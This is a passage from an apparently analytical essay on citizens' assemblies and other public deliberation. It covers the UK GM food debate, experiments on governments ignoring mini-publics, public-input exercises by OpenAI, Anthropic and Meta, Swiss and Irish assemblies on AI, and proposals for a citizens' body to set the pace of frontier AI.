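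An independent team of academics led by Tom Horlick-Jones evaluated the debate. They praised the attempt and found that many participants valued it. But they thought it had too little money and time, and had mainly attracted people who already held strong views. Most people had not heard of the debate. In the team's own survey of 1,363 people, about 36% opposed GM food and 13% supported it, with many of the rest undecided or ambivalent. The open meetings had therefore exaggerated public hostility to GM food, although the wider public shared the participants' mistrust of government and industry.

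The timing was also poor, because the government's scientific review came out just after the meetings ended and the results of large field trials followed in October. In March 2004 ministers rejected a general ban. They approved one type of GM maize in principle but refused GM beet and oilseed rape, because the trials had shown that the way farmers sprayed those crops harmed wildlife. The maize's maker then gave up on selling it in Britain, blaming the conditions attached to the approval.

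Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted, but the trials and a company's commercial decision seem to have mattered more than the 37,000 questionnaires. The government had promised only to take account of the debate, and participants who had asked for a ban could reasonably wonder what difference they had made. The Cambridge board had far more influence on its council than the debate had on the government, though it involved only a tiny fraction as many people.

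### Effects on people who did not take part

Few people can sit on a mini-public, so it can repair trust on a large scale only if it also affects people who merely hear about it. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports that earlier experiments generally found such effects, but that they were mostly modest. Those experiments also tended to describe governments that followed the mini-public's advice, or did not mention what happened to it.

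Real governments are less obliging. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite two reviews of what became of citizens' recommendations.

| Recommendations implemented | 55 mini-publics reviewed by the OECD | 39 Spanish exercises in citizen participation |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 4 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| Some | About 5 in 10 | About 8 in 10 |
| None | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did worse than most. The government rejected 53% of its recommendations, weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, and left about one in ten intact.

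An experiment in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested how 1,309 people in Ireland would react if a government ignored such advice. Participants gave their opinion on a policy, then read about an invented decision that always went against them. In some versions, a mini-public had first made a recommendation, which parliament or the voters in a referendum then followed or overturned. People found the process fairer and were more willing to accept the unwelcome decision when a mini-public had taken part, but these gains largely disappeared if the decision-makers overturned its advice, regardless of whether they were politicians or voters.

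The setup made rejection especially painful. The final decision always went against what participants wanted, so parliament only overturned recommendations they agreed with. They saw ordinary citizens take their side after careful discussion, only for parliament to overrule them. People who disliked the recommendation might have been glad to see it rejected.

Van Dijk and Lefevere gave 3,102 people in Belgium a story about transport policy, in which the government either decided by itself or convened a mini-public and then adopted all, some or none of its proposals. Participants judged the government, the process and the outcome. Compared with a government that decided by itself, convening a mini-public tended to raise support when the government adopted all of the proposals and lower it when the government adopted none.

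The Irish experiment suggests that ignoring an assembly's advice loses most of the benefit of holding one, and the Belgian experiment suggests that it does some harm. Both experiments used short stories about imaginary governments. Ignoring a real assembly might provoke more anger if its members complained on television, or much less if the public had never heard of it.

People also care who takes part. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a mini-public and its conclusions more when they see its members as people like themselves. But the public may value selection by lot less than political theorists do. Jacobs and Kaufmann found in *The right kind of participation?* that a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate than no participation did, but no more legitimate than a process open to anyone who volunteered.

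Most people do not want governments to be bound by a mini-public's recommendations. Bächtiger's *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports that experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland found people very reluctant to give mini-publics such power. A promise to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons, would be a sensible middle course, though neither the Irish nor the Belgian experiment was designed to test it.

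The gains in the Irish experiment came mainly from people with low political trust. An assembly might also win over some of the many Americans who distrust AI companies, but distrust of companies is different from distrust of politicians, so the result may not carry over. If a company picks both the question and the experts, a sceptical public may suspect it of holding the assembly only for publicity.

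### Exercises run by AI companies

In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to design ways for the public to influence how its models behave. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, wrote three years later that it had never come close to what OpenAI's reach could support (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, August 2026). A modest successor followed in 2025, when OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own rules and changed some of the wording. This was closer to a survey than to deliberation, because the participants did not discuss the questions with one another.

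In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's, but could not talk to each other. Anthropic trained a model on the result and found it less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. The company later added a principle about respect for disability rights to the rules for its commercial models. This is some evidence that public input can improve a product, though participants had a say only in how the chatbot should talk, not in whether Anthropic should build or release it.

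Anthropic has since consulted far more people, using an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, but a small internal team had written it, with comments from outside experts and from Claude. Landemore thinks the company has shown that public input works and now lacks only the will to use it. That slightly overstates the evidence, because people interviewed one at a time have no chance to hear opposing views and change their minds.

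Meta came closest to proper deliberation. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to have nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on questions about chatbots such as how open they should be with users and how long a company should keep users' data. Landemore treats the forums as proof that large-scale deliberation is possible, but she does not point to a policy that Meta changed because of them.

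Of the three companies' forums, Meta's first also came closest to deliberating about a failure. Some months earlier, women had reported being groped by other users in Meta's virtual world. But Meta asked the participants for general rules on bullying and harassment and did not ask them to judge how it had handled those complaints.

Landemore now proposes that the companies go much further, using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and producing a draft global constitution within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies in every region would slowly revise or replace it. Governments could not enforce the result in court, but she hopes it would gain moral weight, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

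She is frank about the weaknesses. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A model summarising the world's opinions could therefore replace them with its own, and the companies would control both the model and the summary. The later stages she proposes might correct this, but they would take years, and meanwhile developers could quote the first draft as the will of humanity. It would be safer for an independent body to hold the original answers and write the summary.

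### Independent assemblies on AI

The Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence in French-speaking Switzerland is an example of public deliberation without a commercial developer. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it, working with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 completed a survey and 177 volunteered to take part for four days. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of the volunteers so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education and politics.

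Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and they were better educated and less right-leaning than the other survey respondents. The lottery corrected much of the difference in education but could not correct for a general interest in politics or AI, which probably leads people to give up two weekends for deliberating.

The participants met in November 2025. On the first weekend, they heard from experts and two members of parliament and identified eight groups of issues. On the second, they reduced these to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users follow good practice, and a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses. They had more freedom to choose the issues than participants in most company exercises did.

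EPFL, the organiser, still had some influence. One of its professors gave the main introduction to AI, and the assembly went on to recommend lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients. Participants also viewed AI more favourably after the event than before. None of this shows that anyone steered them, and in an exit survey they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people do not always notice how a teacher has framed a subject. If an AI company had organised the same event and participants had recommended more funding for that company, a high neutrality score would have satisfied few outsiders.

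IPPOSI, a charity for patients' organisations, ran an earlier Irish exercise on AI in health care, convening 24 people from September to December 2024. They called for strong legislation and regulation to ensure that the health sector uses AI ethically, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The Irish and Swiss recommendations were not binding.

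| Exercise | Who set the question | What changed | Did it follow a safety failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, with some freedom for the ten teams | Prototypes, then a later survey that altered some rules | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its nonprofit partner | An experimental model and one principle for commercial models | No |
| Meta, 2022–24 | Meta, with its academic partners | No policy change that Landemore mentions | Only loosely, in 2022 |
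| Irish jury, 2024 | A patients' charity | Advice to government | No |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The participants, within the subject of AI | Advice to government and society | No |

In 2026, supporters of public deliberation on AI called for more citizens' assemblies than they held. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommended one. The report came out of a day-long meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh that spring, which was for stakeholders rather than a mini-public. In June, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Connected by Data's campaign, *Citizens' Track on AI*, aims to build citizens' deliberation into international talks. All of these efforts began before the public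 knew about the Hugging Face break-in.

### Proposals after the 2026 incidents

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of developers and governments. It was published in September, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for a slower pace. Its argument uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, but the others then go hungry.

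Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 6 and an empty bag is worth nothing. If *q* is the probability that everyone else stays, a hunter should stay only when

10 × *q* > 6,

which means when *q* is above 60%. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who is only half sure of the others will go after it. Landemore and Tang think developers and governments are in the same position. Each would prefer a slowdown that everyone observed to a race, but will keep racing unless it expects the others to slow down.

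They conclude that the parties need assurance more than coercion. Someone has to verify that each developer is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness everyone trusts has to confirm it. They doubt that evaluators who are hired by developers and apply the developers' own risk limits could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

Their doubt about the evaluators is reasonable, but an assembly would be an odd replacement. It could say what pace of AI development people want, which nobody has properly asked them, but it would still need technical inspectors to find out whether anyone was keeping to that pace. American and Chinese leaders who distrust each other's inspectors might not trust several hundred strangers either. The stag hunt may also be the wrong model, because a government that would rather win the race than share a slowdown has no reason to slow down, even if it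 is sure the others will.

A citizens' jury would be smaller, easier to arrange and closer to what succeeded in Cambridge. It could examine a single episode, such as the decision to let the hacking test continue, and judge whether OpenAI had accepted a risk that the public would have refused. Xiyue thinks assemblies do this kind of review well. The jurors would need OpenAI's records of the June alert and expert advisers whom the company had not chosen. A legislature or a state attorney general would probably have to convene the jury, because OpenAI could refuse to give the records to anyone without the legal power to demand them.
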